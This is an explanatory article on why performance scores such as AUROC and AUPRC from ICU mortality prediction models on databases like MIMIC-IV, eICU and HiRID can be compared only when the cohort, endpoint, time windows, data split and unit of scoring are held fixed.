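# Why Clinical Machine-Learning Scores Can Be Compared Only Within the Same Task Setup

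## Clinical prediction tasks and the benchmarks built from hospital records

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the chance of a future event, such as death or a long stay. Researchers train these models on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then test them on other past patients. Most papers summarize the test results in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

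Two papers published in August 2026 describe their task as intensive care unit (ICU) mortality prediction, and both use version 3.1 of the MIMIC-IV database. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.900 on three test sets. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* (Falcone, Forestiero and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.940. The higher score does not by itself show that the second model is better, because scores can be compared only within the same task setup.

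But the two groups gave their models different tasks. Uddin and colleagues took 31,142 patients who were still in intensive care 48 hours after arriving and used only data from those 48 hours to predict who would die before leaving the hospital. Falcone and colleagues took 918 hospital admissions, used data from the whole admission, and counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge as well as deaths in hospital. Their inputs include the discharge summary, which doctors write when the stay is over, so nobody could run this model on a patient's second day. They call the design retrospective and don't claim otherwise. The summary probably doesn't fully explain the model's score of 0.940, since the same algorithm reached 0.907 on structured variables alone, though those also came from the entire admission. The 0.940 may reflect a better model, but it may also reflect later information, patients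 whose outcomes are easier to tell apart, the inclusion of deaths after discharge, or luck in a test set of about 300 records with 24 deaths.

Equal scores from different task setups are no safer to compare. *Predicting ICU In-Hospital Mortality Using Adaptive Transformer Layer Fusion* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.894 on MIMIC-IV, which is within the range reported by Uddin and colleagues. The study used only the first 24 hours of data and kept all 65,366 patients, including those who died or went home within two days.

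In general, scores are comparable when researchers hold everything but the model fixed. Otherwise, a difference in scores could have several causes. Most of the work in applying this rule is specifying what must be held fixed.

### Hospital records and the open databases

An electronic health record is the hospital's digital file on a patient: age and sex, diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions, images and the notes that staff write. Intensive care produces an especially dense one, because staff there monitor very sick patients around the clock. It is also irregular. A nurse may chart a heart rate every few minutes during a resuscitation and every few hours overnight, and a laboratory may measure some substance twice in a day or never. Hospitals keep all this in order to treat people, and Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health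 record dataset*, point out that the archives holding it usually don't suit research. A few hospitals and companies have released de-identified copies, and five of these recur throughout the literature:

- MIMIC-III holds more than 60,000 ICU stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) dates to 2001–2012.
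- MIMIC-IV, its successor from the same hospital, covers 2008 to 2022. Version 3.1, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe in *MIMIC-IV*, has 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people.
- eICU covers many hospitals at once. Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani (2019), in *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset*, count 200,859 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.
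- HiRID holds more than 33,000 admissions to the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, from 2008 to 2016. Its strength is time resolution, with most vital signs every two minutes, as Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) explain in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*.
- AmsterdamUMCdb holds 23,172 adult admissions to intensive and high-dependency care in Amsterdam from 2003 to 2016.

The two MIMIC databases overlap, so a model trained on one and tested on the other may be tested on patients it was trained on. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) avoids this by using only MIMIC-IV stays from after the MIMIC-III period. Using a model across hospitals also requires harmonization, which means mapping their records to common variables, units and time scales. When Uddin and colleagues applied their model to eICU, they found that some hospitals reported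 C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in milligrams per decilitre and others in milligrams per litre, although both were labelled with the same unit.

### One task, built from one patient

An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia, enters the ICU at hour 0. At hour 90 she is well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but she gets worse there and dies at hour 210, still in the hospital. A researcher has to make several decisions to turn her record into one example for a prediction model. The example here follows the decisions that Uddin and colleagues made.

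The *cohort* is the set of patients or hospital stays left after the researcher applies the inclusion and exclusion criteria. Here the criteria are adult age, a first ICU stay, and at least 48 hours in the ICU, so a patient who died or moved to the ward at hour 40 would be excluded. The 48-hour minimum removes more than half of the 65,366 first stays. Most of the patients it removes left the ICU early and survived, but 1,994 died in the ICU before hour 48, and another 926 left early and died later in the hospital. Together these make up about two in five of the hospital deaths among all patients with first stays, and the model doesn't have to predict any of them.

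The next component is the *endpoint*, the event or value to predict, as the researcher computes it from the records. Its recorded value for one patient is the *label*. Because the woman died on the ward, the same data would be labeled "died" if the endpoint were death before hospital discharge, but "survived" if it were death in the ICU.

Three choices concern time. The *prediction time* is when the model must make its prediction, here hour 48. The *observation window* is the period before then whose data the model may use, here hours 0 to 48. The *prediction horizon* is the period after the prediction time in which the event must occur for the patient to count as positive. Here it runs to the end of the hospital stay, so her death at hour 210 makes her a positive example. A 24-hour horizon would end at hour 72 and make her a negative example.

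Some data may be off limits even inside the window. Uddin and colleagues permit age, sex, 15 vital-sign variables and 27 laboratory measurements. They leave out diagnosis codes because MIMIC-IV stores these without a time and hospitals typically assign them at discharge. Some of this caution came from an audit, which showed that an earlier version of their model used the total length of the ICU stay as an input, even though nobody knows that at hour 48.

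The *data split* determines whether a patient's records are used to train the model or to test it. Uddin and colleagues trained on stays from 2008 to 2016 and tested on other stays from those years and on two later periods, with each patient appearing only once. Falcone and colleagues split by admission, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, and they acknowledge that this may slightly inflate their results.

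The last part of the setup is the *metric*. Many papers report the AUPRC as well as the AUROC. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged patients who have the event) against recall (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags). Its chance level equals the *prevalence*, the share of scored examples that are positive. Both metrics can change when the same model is scored on different patients.

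These decisions and the data source make up the *task setup*, which is everything that defines a prediction problem except the model. A *task adaptation* changes one or more parts of an existing setup but keeps the task's name. An example is moving the prediction time from hour 48 to hour 24 and still calling the task "mortality prediction."

### What a dataset leaves open and a benchmark fixes

Using the same database fixes only the first part of a task setup, and only if the paper gives the version. MIMIC-IV, for example, grew from 73,181 ICU stays in version 2.2 to 94,458 in version 3.0. Users must decide the rest. Johnson and colleagues deliberately did not clean the data, so that the database would reflect real hospital records, including their implausible values. They also left investigators to decide how to treat repeat stays. A patient who leaves the ICU for a planned procedure and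 then returns has two stays in the database, as does a patient who relapses on the ward and is readmitted, because no systematic method could distinguish the two cases.

With this much freedom, papers end up with very different cohorts. Uddin and colleagues ended with 31,142 patients and Wang and colleagues with 65,366. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) also starts from first ICU admissions in MIMIC-IV, requires a hospital stay of more than 24 hours, and drops patients with too much missing data, which leaves 45,153. None of these choices is a mistake, but Yèche and colleagues conclude that papers using the raw databases cannot be compared fairly without well-defined tasks.

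A benchmark is a dataset with a published task setup, usually code that anyone with access to the data can run to get the same patients, labels and test set. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues introduced the benchmark that shaped this field in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (preprint 2017, journal version 2019). They said that differences in datasets and task definitions had made progress hard to measure, so they built four tasks on MIMIC-III.

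The benchmark code first drops every hospital admission with more than one ICU stay or with a transfer between units, so that each hospital outcome belongs to a single ICU stay. It then drops patients under 18, which leaves 42,276 stays by 33,798 patients. It keeps 17 physiological variables from the recorded events, along with traits such as height and age, and sets aside a fixed 15% of patients for testing. All four tasks are built from this data.

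| Task | When the model predicts | What it predicts | Training and test examples | Main metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-hospital mortality | Once, from the first 48 hours | Death before hospital discharge | 17,903 and 3,236 stays | AUROC |
| Decompensation (rapid worsening) | Every hour from hour 4 | Death within the next 24 hours | 2,908,414 and 523,208 hourly points | AUROC |
| Length of stay | Every hour from hour 4 | Remaining length of stay, in ten ranges | 2,925,434 and 525,912 hourly points | Weighted kappa, which penalizes a guess more the further off it is |
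| Phenotyping | Once, after the whole stay | Which of 25 conditions the patient had | 35,621 and 6,281 stays | AUROC, averaged over the conditions |

The mortality and decompensation tasks both predict death and draw on the same base cohort, but prevalence is 13.23% in the first and 2.06% in the second because they count examples differently. A patient who dies after ten days contributes one positive example to the mortality task, but about 200 negative hours followed by 24 positive ones to the hourly decompensation task. Phenotyping is hardly prediction in the everyday sense, since the model is given data from the full stay. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III have no timestamps, so nobody can be sure when a diagnosis was made.

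Later groups have borrowed these tasks and changed them. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) adopts the mortality task but adds clinical notes as an input. This excludes patients without a note in the first 48 hours and cuts the test set by about a quarter, from 3,236 stays to 2,448. Yèche and colleagues applied the mortality task to their Swiss data for reproducibility, but their model predicts at 24 hours. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues rebuilt all four tasks on eICU, using 20 input variables, including the admission diagnosis, and only patients with at least 15 records. They report a decompensation rate of around 6.5%, three times the original figure, but theirs is a share of patients, whereas the original is a share of hours.

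### Reading a difference between two scores

Even a small gap can be informative when the setup is fixed. Uddin and colleagues ran gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on the same stays with the same window and split as their own neural network. Gradient boosting scored 0.007 to 0.011 AUROC higher on the MIMIC-IV test sets. That gap is a fraction of the one between their paper and that of Falcone and colleagues, but it is far better evidence about which model ranks patients better. The same paper also compares models with different setups. In the later test periods, the network beats three standard severity scores by 0.15 to 0.19, but those scores use the first 24 hours of data and the network uses 48. Uddin and colleagues state this difference and offer the scores as clinical reference points. These numbers can't show how much of the gap comes from the extra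 day.

"Model" here covers everything between the permitted inputs and the final risk estimate. Harutyunyan and colleagues gave their logistic regression 714 summary features computed from the 17 variables, while their LSTMs (neural networks that read a sequence step by step) received the measurements as a time series. The choice of features may partly explain why the LSTMs did better, and the authors expected better features to help the linear models. Chance may also explain some differences in score. On the mortality task, three of the six LSTM variants did not significantly beat logistic regression, and the authors attribute the unclear ranking to the small test set.

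When two scores come from different setups as well as different models, a difference between them has more possible explanations. In *Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) write that "changes, however minor, can render results incomparable." A change of cohort or window may happen to leave a score the same, but a reader who has only the two scores can't tell whether it did. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues write that their AUROCs on eICU compare favourably with those on MIMIC-III. That may be true of the numbers, but the hospitals, patients and inputs all differ along with the model.

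Harutyunyan and colleagues attempted a more careful comparison of this kind. Rajkomar and colleagues had used the first 24 hours of data to predict which patients would stay longer than seven days, and had reported AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 on two private datasets. To match that task, Harutyunyan and colleagues took their own length-of-stay model at hour 24, added up its probabilities for all the ranges of seven days or more, and got an AUROC of 0.84. The endpoint, prediction time and metric now matched, but the hospitals and records still differed. Harutyunyan and colleagues called the result "comparable", which is fair as a rough check, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 across different hospitals is too small to rank the models.

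## What AUROC and AUPRC measure, and why they change with the patients scored

AUROC and AUPRC both summarize how well a model ranks patients, so both depend on which patients it has to rank. For AUROC this follows from the definition, which pairs a randomly chosen positive example with a randomly chosen negative one. If S+ and S− are their scores, then

AUROC = Pr(S+ > S−) + ½ Pr(S+ = S−)

The distributions of S+ and S− depend on both the model and the patients it scores, so an AUROC describes the model and the patient population together.

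### One model, three AUROCs

Suppose a fixed model's scores for patients who die follow N(1,1), the normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The survivors are of two kinds. Hard negatives were very sick, and their scores follow N(0,1). Easy negatives, such as patients who stay overnight for observation after routine surgery, have scores that follow N(−2,1).

The difference between two independent scores of this kind is also normal, with variance 2. The chance that a positive outscores a negative is therefore Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two means and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. d is 1 for the hard negatives, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76, and 3 for the easy ones, which gives about 0.98. If the survivors are an equal mix, half the pairs are of each kind and the AUROC is the average, 0.87. If there are nine easy negatives for every hard one,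 the AUROC is 0.96.

The same model produced all of these numbers, and the cohorts could also have the same prevalence, with 100 deaths and 900 survivors in each. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that appears similar. The model's AUROC was 0.89 across all hospital visits, two thirds of which ended with the patient being sent home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among patients admitted from that department.

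### What "independent of prevalence" means

AUROC is the area under the curve of sensitivity against one minus specificity as the threshold moves. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the model flags at a given threshold, and specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. If a researcher copied every negative in a test set ten times, prevalence would fall but AUROC would not change. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves more generally that AUROC is constant when the ratio of positives to negatives changes but the distribution of patient features within each class does not. Researchers often say that AUROC does not depend on prevalence, and Dutta and colleagues call it "incidence independent", which is true in this narrow sense.

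In hospital data, prevalence rarely changes alone. When a cohort rule lowers prevalence by adding patients, the new patients may be easier or harder to rank than those already included. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* similarly notes that hospitals or studies that differ a lot in prevalence may also differ in case mix. A new endpoint moves patients from one class to the other. If the endpoint changes from death before discharge to death within 24 hours, a patient who will die in the hospital next week becomes a negative, and is probably hard to distinguish from the positives.

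Van Amsterdam also explains when to expect the condition to hold. In many diagnostic tasks, the disease causes the features, as pneumonia causes fever. Another clinic may see more pneumonia, but if the disease looks the same there, AUROC stays the same. In most prognostic tasks, including most ICU mortality tasks, the features are instead present characteristics that affect a future outcome. When another clinic's patients have different characteristics, the features within each outcome class differ too.

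The simulation in the same paper includes two populations, each with an average risk of one in three. One represents general practice and the other a hospital, where patients' risks are closer together. A model that gave each patient's exact risk would have an AUROC of about 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. Even this model can't reliably distinguish who will have the event among patients with nearly equal risks, because the outcome is largely due to chance.

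Van Amsterdam then checked the theory against 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUROC from the original study to the validation was about eight times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence because only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models.

The sensitivity and specificity of a diagnostic test also depend on the patients tested. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous trait, such as blood sugar. A test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off, so its performance depends on how many people are near it. At the same prevalence of 20%, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% when the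 trait's distribution had a single peak, but 98% and 99% when most people were clearly ill or clearly well.

A change in case mix can lower a model's AUROC even when nothing is wrong with the model, and it can also hide a real problem. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with one predictor and then tested it on patients among whom that predictor varied 25% less. The median AUROC, also called the c-statistic, fell from 0.92 to 0.88, although the relation between predictor and outcome had not changed. In another simulation, they made the new patients more varied and weakened the predictor's real effect. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, but it would have been about 0.96 if the original coefficient had still been right.

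### Precision, prevalence and AUPRC

Precision depends on prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity don't change. Let π be the prevalence. Out of all patients scored, the model correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × π, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

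Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, it flags 80 of the 100 positives and 90 of the 900 negatives, so its precision is 80/170, or about 47%. At 1% prevalence, it flags 8 of the 10 positives and 99 of the 990 negatives, so its precision drops to 8/107, or about 7.5%, even though it separates the two classes as well as before.

AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall (another name for sensitivity), so it changes with prevalence as well. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two metrics in a form that makes the difference easy to see:

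AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / Pr(S > t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen positive, E is the average over all positives, FPR(t) is the share of negatives who score above t, and Pr(S > t) is the share of all patients who score above t. Prevalence appears in the AUPRC formula and also affects Pr(S > t). When the model in the worked example is tested against hard negatives only, its AUPRC is about 0.29 at 10% prevalence and about 0.04 at 1%, while its AUROC is 0.76 at both.

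McDermott and colleagues show that the rarity of positives isn't a good reason to choose AUPRC over AUROC, although many papers recommend doing so. They consider the effect of swapping a negative with the positive ranked just below it. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a hospital that can act on only a few alerts, but that isn't a general reason to prefer it for comparing models.

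AUPRC also depends on how event rates differ between groups in the cohort. When one group of patients has a much higher event rate than another, its members fill the top of the ranking, where improvements raise AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1% and used two procedures that repeatedly picked the model version with the best overall AUPRC. In the more realistic procedure, AUROC fell in the low-rate group. On real datasets, the pattern was mixed when the groups' event rates were similar and clearer when they were far apart.

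*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) makes a reasonable case against relying on AUROC too. It argues that AUROC misleads hospitals that are deciding whether to install an alarm, because patients deteriorate on only about 2% of patient-days. At that rate, a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. This is consistent with McDermott and colleagues, who separate comparing algorithms in general from choosing one for a known use. A hospital needs to know how many alerts its staff would face, which requires knowing the model's precision at the hospital's own prevalence and threshold.

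### The unit of scoring

A test set also needs a *unit of scoring*, which is what counts as one example: a patient, a stay, an hour or a single set of vital signs. Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*, reviewed 48 studies of early warning scores, which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. Of these studies, 34 used each patient's whole episode as one case, 12 used each set of observations, and two used both. Studies that use whole episodes have to reduce each episode's many scores to one. Half of the whole-episode studies used the score from a single moment, mostly the first, and most of the others used the highest.

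AUROC measures different things depending on whether each observation or each stay is scored. As *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* explains, an AUROC computed on observations is the probability that a random observation followed by an event within the time limit scores higher than a random observation that was not. Both observations may come from the same patient on different days, and a patient with a long stay contributes to far more pairs than one with a short stay. If each stay is instead given its highest score, a long stay has more chances for a false alarm. At a specificity of 94.5% per observation, a patient who has no event would have a 68% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent observations. Observations of one patient resemble each other, so the actual chance is lower, but it can't be calculated from the specificity alone.

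*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports results per observation and per encounter for six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. The table compares two of these scores at thresholds that give nearly equal sensitivity per observation. They are the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which staff can add up by hand, and the Rothman Index, a commercial product. Precision per encounter was calculated from the published counts.

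| | NEWS, threshold 5 | Rothman Index, threshold 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations that trigger an alert | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Sensitivity per observation | 51.5% | 51.2% |
| Precision per observation | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Encounters with at least one alert | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Sensitivity per encounter | 84.2% | 70.7% |
| Precision per encounter | 12.2% | 15.5% |

NEWS has better precision than the Rothman Index per observation but worse precision per encounter. The Rothman Index triggers on more observations but fewer encounters, so its alerts must be concentrated in fewer patients. The time limit also explains part of the change, because an observation counts as positive only if the patient dies on the ward or goes to intensive care within 24 hours, while an encounter counts as positive if either happens at any later point in the stay.

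AUPRC is especially sensitive to the unit of scoring because prevalence changes with that unit. Dutta and colleagues report that their sepsis model has an AUPRC of 0.24 when scored per encounter, but 0.05 when every prediction is scored separately and sepsis must follow within 24 hours.

Changing the unit doesn't always reorder the models. In *Are observation selection methods important when comparing early warning score performance?*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) were concerned that sicker patients have their vital signs taken more often, and tested the effect on about 1.56 million sets of observations. According to *assessing early warning score performance*, a news summary of the study, using many observations per episode did not appear to bias the ranking of the scores, as long as none of them included age. This finding is only about how the scores rank against each other, so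 it doesn't justify comparing a per-stay AUROC in one paper with a per-observation AUROC in another.

### Why equal gains are not always equal

One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, with ties counting half. A gain from 0.70 to 0.72 reduces the wrong pairs by one fifteenth, from 30 in 100 to 28, while a gain from 0.95 to 0.97 reduces them by two fifths, from 5 in 100 to 3. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variances, as in the worked example, the class means must move apart by about 0.08 standard deviations for the first gain and about 0.33 for the second.

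A baseline can be high only because the cohort is easy, so a gain at a high baseline is not always the greater achievement. Suppose a new model raises the AUROC against hard negatives from 0.76 to 0.80 and does no better on the easy ones. The same improvement for the very sick patients then raises the cohort's AUROC by 0.04 if all the survivors are hard negatives, by 0.02 if half are, and by 0.004 if one in ten is, a gain most readers would dismiss.

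### Calibration and sampling error

Neither metric measures calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the event. Halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking and both scores unchanged, but the predictions would be too low. According to van Amsterdam, a perfectly calibrated prognostic model stays calibrated when the mix of patients changes, as long as patients with the same features still have the same risk, but its AUROC may change. Good calibration in one cohort is therefore no evidence that AUROC will stay the same in another, and a change in AUROC does not by itself show that a prognostic model has failed.

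Scores also vary by chance. When Nieboer and colleagues drew training and test patients from identical populations, with 40 patients in each set, the middle half of the test AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. With 200 patients in each set, the range narrowed to 0.91 to 0.93. The amount of chance variation depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. The test set of Falcone and colleagues had 24 deaths among about 300 records, so an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.03 by the usual approximation. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) require at least 150 positives and 150 negatives in each of their randomly generated tasks, partly to limit this error.

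Scoring every hour produces millions of examples from the same patients. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which still amount to 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. When Dutta and colleagues compute confidence intervals, they allow for this by resampling whole encounters and accounting for patients who have more than one.

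### Adjusting scores for prevalence and case mix

The simplest way to adjust AUPRC for prevalence is to divide it by its chance level. This ratio helps in reading a single result but doesn't make two results comparable. *CODE-II* (2025), which describes a large dataset of heart recordings, gives the example of an AUPRC of 0.60 for a condition with 5% prevalence, which is 12 times chance. A perfect model would score 20 times chance at that prevalence but only twice chance at 50%. Against hard negatives, the model in the worked example scores about three times chance at 10% prevalence and about four times chance at 1%, though it separates the classes equally well in both cases.

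A more careful method rescales precision and recall before computing the area. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, implements one version, the area under the precision-recall-gain curve. Precision gain is (precision − π) / [(1 − π) × precision], where π is prevalence. This simplifies to 1 − (1 − specificity)/sensitivity, so prevalence cancels out. Recall gain still depends on prevalence, and the area can be ill-defined in small samples with few positives, which are common in medicine.

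Researchers can also use each study's sensitivity and specificity to recompute precision at a common prevalence. This corrects for the ratio of positives to negatives but not for differences in the kinds of patients in each group. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection with two published evaluations. One compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other tested the general population, and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first study and a 50% chance based on the second.

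Correcting AUROC for case mix requires data on individual patients. In the worked example, a researcher who could tell easy survivors from hard ones could weight them to the same proportions in every cohort and get the same AUROC each time. Real patients aren't labeled easy or hard, so the researcher would have to weight by recorded traits such as age, diagnosis and severity, and would miss any difference the records don't capture.

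Nieboer and colleagues instead use a benchmark called the *model-based c-statistic*. The researcher runs the model on the new patients, treats its predicted risks as correct, simulates outcomes from them many times, and computes the AUROC on these outcomes. The result is the AUROC to expect from this case mix if the model is correct. They tried it on a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. The model's AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. The benchmark ranged from 0.69 to 0.80, so even a correct model would have had quite different scores across these studies. In one study the model scored 0.68 against a benchmark of 0.69, so case mix explains most of the drop from 0.71. In another it scored 0.64 against a benchmark of 0.70, which suggests a problem with the model's coefficients in that population.

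The benchmark can separate these two explanations, but it can't be computed from a published AUROC alone, because it requires each patient's predictors and a model that outputs risks. Reweighting also can't correct for a different endpoint or prediction time, or replace patients excluded by the cohort rules. For example, if a study excludes everyone who left the ICU before hour 48, no weighting of the remaining patients will show how well the model ranks the ones who left.

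## The cohort: which patients and stays are counted

Most studies of ICU mortality set a minimum length of stay and an age limit. Many also keep only one stay per patient, require a certain amount of data, or cover only one type of unit.

### How each rule changes the task

The minimum stay usually excludes more patients than any other criterion, including both very sick patients and mildly ill ones. Uddin and colleagues required a stay of at least 48 hours. About 8.5% of the patients excluded by this rule died in the hospital, compared with 13.4% of those who remained, so the rule raised the prevalence of death, which tends to raise AUPRC. But many of the excluded patients were probably easy to classify, because they were either dying on arrival or in the ICU for a single night of observation, and removing such patients tends to lower AUROC.

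A national study of 400,248 ICU patients, *The performance of acute versus antecedent patient characteristics for 1-year mortality prediction*, found that data on the acute illness lost predictive power as the minimum stay increased. At admission, a model that combined these data with the patient's earlier characteristics predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.84. Among patients who stayed at least three days, the earlier characteristics alone predicted better than the acute data, but with an AUROC of only 0.68. The patients who remain may be more alike, or the early measurements may be out of date.

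Studies differ in how they count repeat ICU stays. Uddin and colleagues took each patient's first ICU stay and dropped the patient if that stay was too short. If they had removed short stays first, some of these patients would have remained in the cohort with a later stay. Van de Water and colleagues include every adult stay that passes their other rules. If the endpoint is death in the ICU, a patient who survives one stay and dies in the next then contributes a negative example and a positive one, which may look much alike. A first-stay rule keeps the negative and drops the positive, so it could move the score either way. A first-stay rule also can't be applied to HiRID, which identifies stays but not patients.

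A minimum age of 15 rather than 18 probably makes little difference in an adult ICU. A narrow age range matters more, because age helps predict death and a model can't make much use of it among patients of similar age.

Rules about missing data favor patients whom staff monitored closely. Van de Water and colleagues excluded stays with measurements in fewer than four separate hours, or with a gap of 12 hours or more. Uddin and colleagues had no such rule for eICU, but their model's AUROC was higher in stays with more complete records. It was 0.775 in stays without a recorded Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside rating of consciousness, and 0.852 in stays with one. In the 11,189 stays with a recorded Glasgow Coma Scale, an arterial line and a full set of core laboratory tests, it was 0.863.

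The network probably did worse in the stays without a recorded coma scale partly because it lacked an important input. Those stays were not harder to predict for every method. APACHE IVa, an established severity score with its own neurological assessment, had an AUROC of 0.795 in them and 0.788 in the stays with a recorded coma scale.

Scores also vary with the type of unit. Across eight types of ICU in eICU, the same model's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.87.

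### Six hours of difference on HiRID

Van de Water and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on cohort rules with Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB), their software for building the same prediction tasks from several databases. YAIB's mortality task uses the first 24 hours of data to predict death in the ICU and excludes stays shorter than 30 hours. The HiRID benchmark by Yèche and colleagues also predicts ICU death at 24 hours, but it excludes only stays shorter than 24 hours. YAIB's scores on HiRID were much lower than that benchmark's, so van de Water and colleagues reran their models with the 24-hour minimum.

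Each cell of the table gives AUROC and then AUPRC. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a neural network similar to the LSTM.

| Model | YAIB, 30-hour minimum | YAIB, 24-hour minimum | HiRID benchmark, 24-hour minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.840 / 0.369 | 0.872 / 0.431 | 0.890 / 0.581 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.845 / 0.406 | 0.879 / 0.477 | 0.905 / 0.626 |
| GRU | 0.848 / 0.394 | 0.882 / 0.461 | 0.900 / 0.603 |
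| Temporal convolutional network | 0.846 / 0.392 | 0.878 / 0.452 | 0.897 / 0.602 |
| Transformer | 0.849 / 0.394 | 0.882 / 0.471 | 0.908 / 0.610 |

The 24-hour minimum raised every model's AUROC by 0.032 to 0.034. Within either YAIB cohort, the best and worst of the five models differed by at most 0.010, so changing the exclusion rule by six hours affected AUROC more than three times as much as the choice among these models.

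Van de Water and colleagues call the cause "causal leakage", meaning leakage from patients who are already dead or about to die at the time of prediction. A patient who is dead at hour 24 can still pass a 24-hour minimum if the record continues after the death. The model is then detecting a death that has already happened, which is ordinary label leakage. A patient who will die at hour 26 is a less clear case. The model uses only data that a doctor would have at hour 24, but the patient's blood pressure may already be collapsing, and a warning would come too late to help. The 30-hour minimum also removes survivors about to be discharged, who are the healthiest patients in the cohort.

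Published counts give a rough idea of how easy these patients are to rank. YAIB's 30-hour cohort has 12,859 stays and 1,097 deaths, while the 24-hour cohort of Yèche and colleagues has 14,962 stays and about 1,254 deaths. If the whole difference comes from the shorter stays, the looser rule adds about 2,100 stays, including about 157 deaths. About a quarter of all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived then include at least one added patient. If the GRU ranked the other pairs no better than before, it would have to rank about 98% of these pairs correctly for its AUROC to rise from 0.848 to 0.882. Slightly more of the pairs include an added survivor than an added death, so patients about to leave may explain as much of the gain as patients about to die. Prevalence is about the same in the two cohorts (8.5% and 8.4%), so it can't explain the rise in AUPRC.

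According to van de Water and colleagues, aligning the exclusion criteria accounted for half of the difference from the HiRID benchmark. Half is a reasonable average over the two metrics, but the share is much larger for AUROC than for AUPRC. For the GRU, the alignment closed 0.034 of a 0.052 gap in AUROC, or about two thirds, but only 0.067 of a 0.209 gap in AUPRC, or about one third. The shares for the other models are similar, from 56% to 64% for AUROC and from 29% to 36% for AUPRC. For gradient boosting, these shares are based on the version by Yèche and colleagues that summarizes each patient's history, because YAIB's version does so too. Van de Water and colleagues had used a weaker version for comparison, which includes only current values.

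They attribute the rest to the additional inputs in the HiRID benchmark, especially drugs. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding those inputs to YAIB. Yèche and colleagues also used data in five-minute steps and a single fixed split, whereas YAIB uses hourly steps and averages results over repeated splits. Any of these differences could have contributed.

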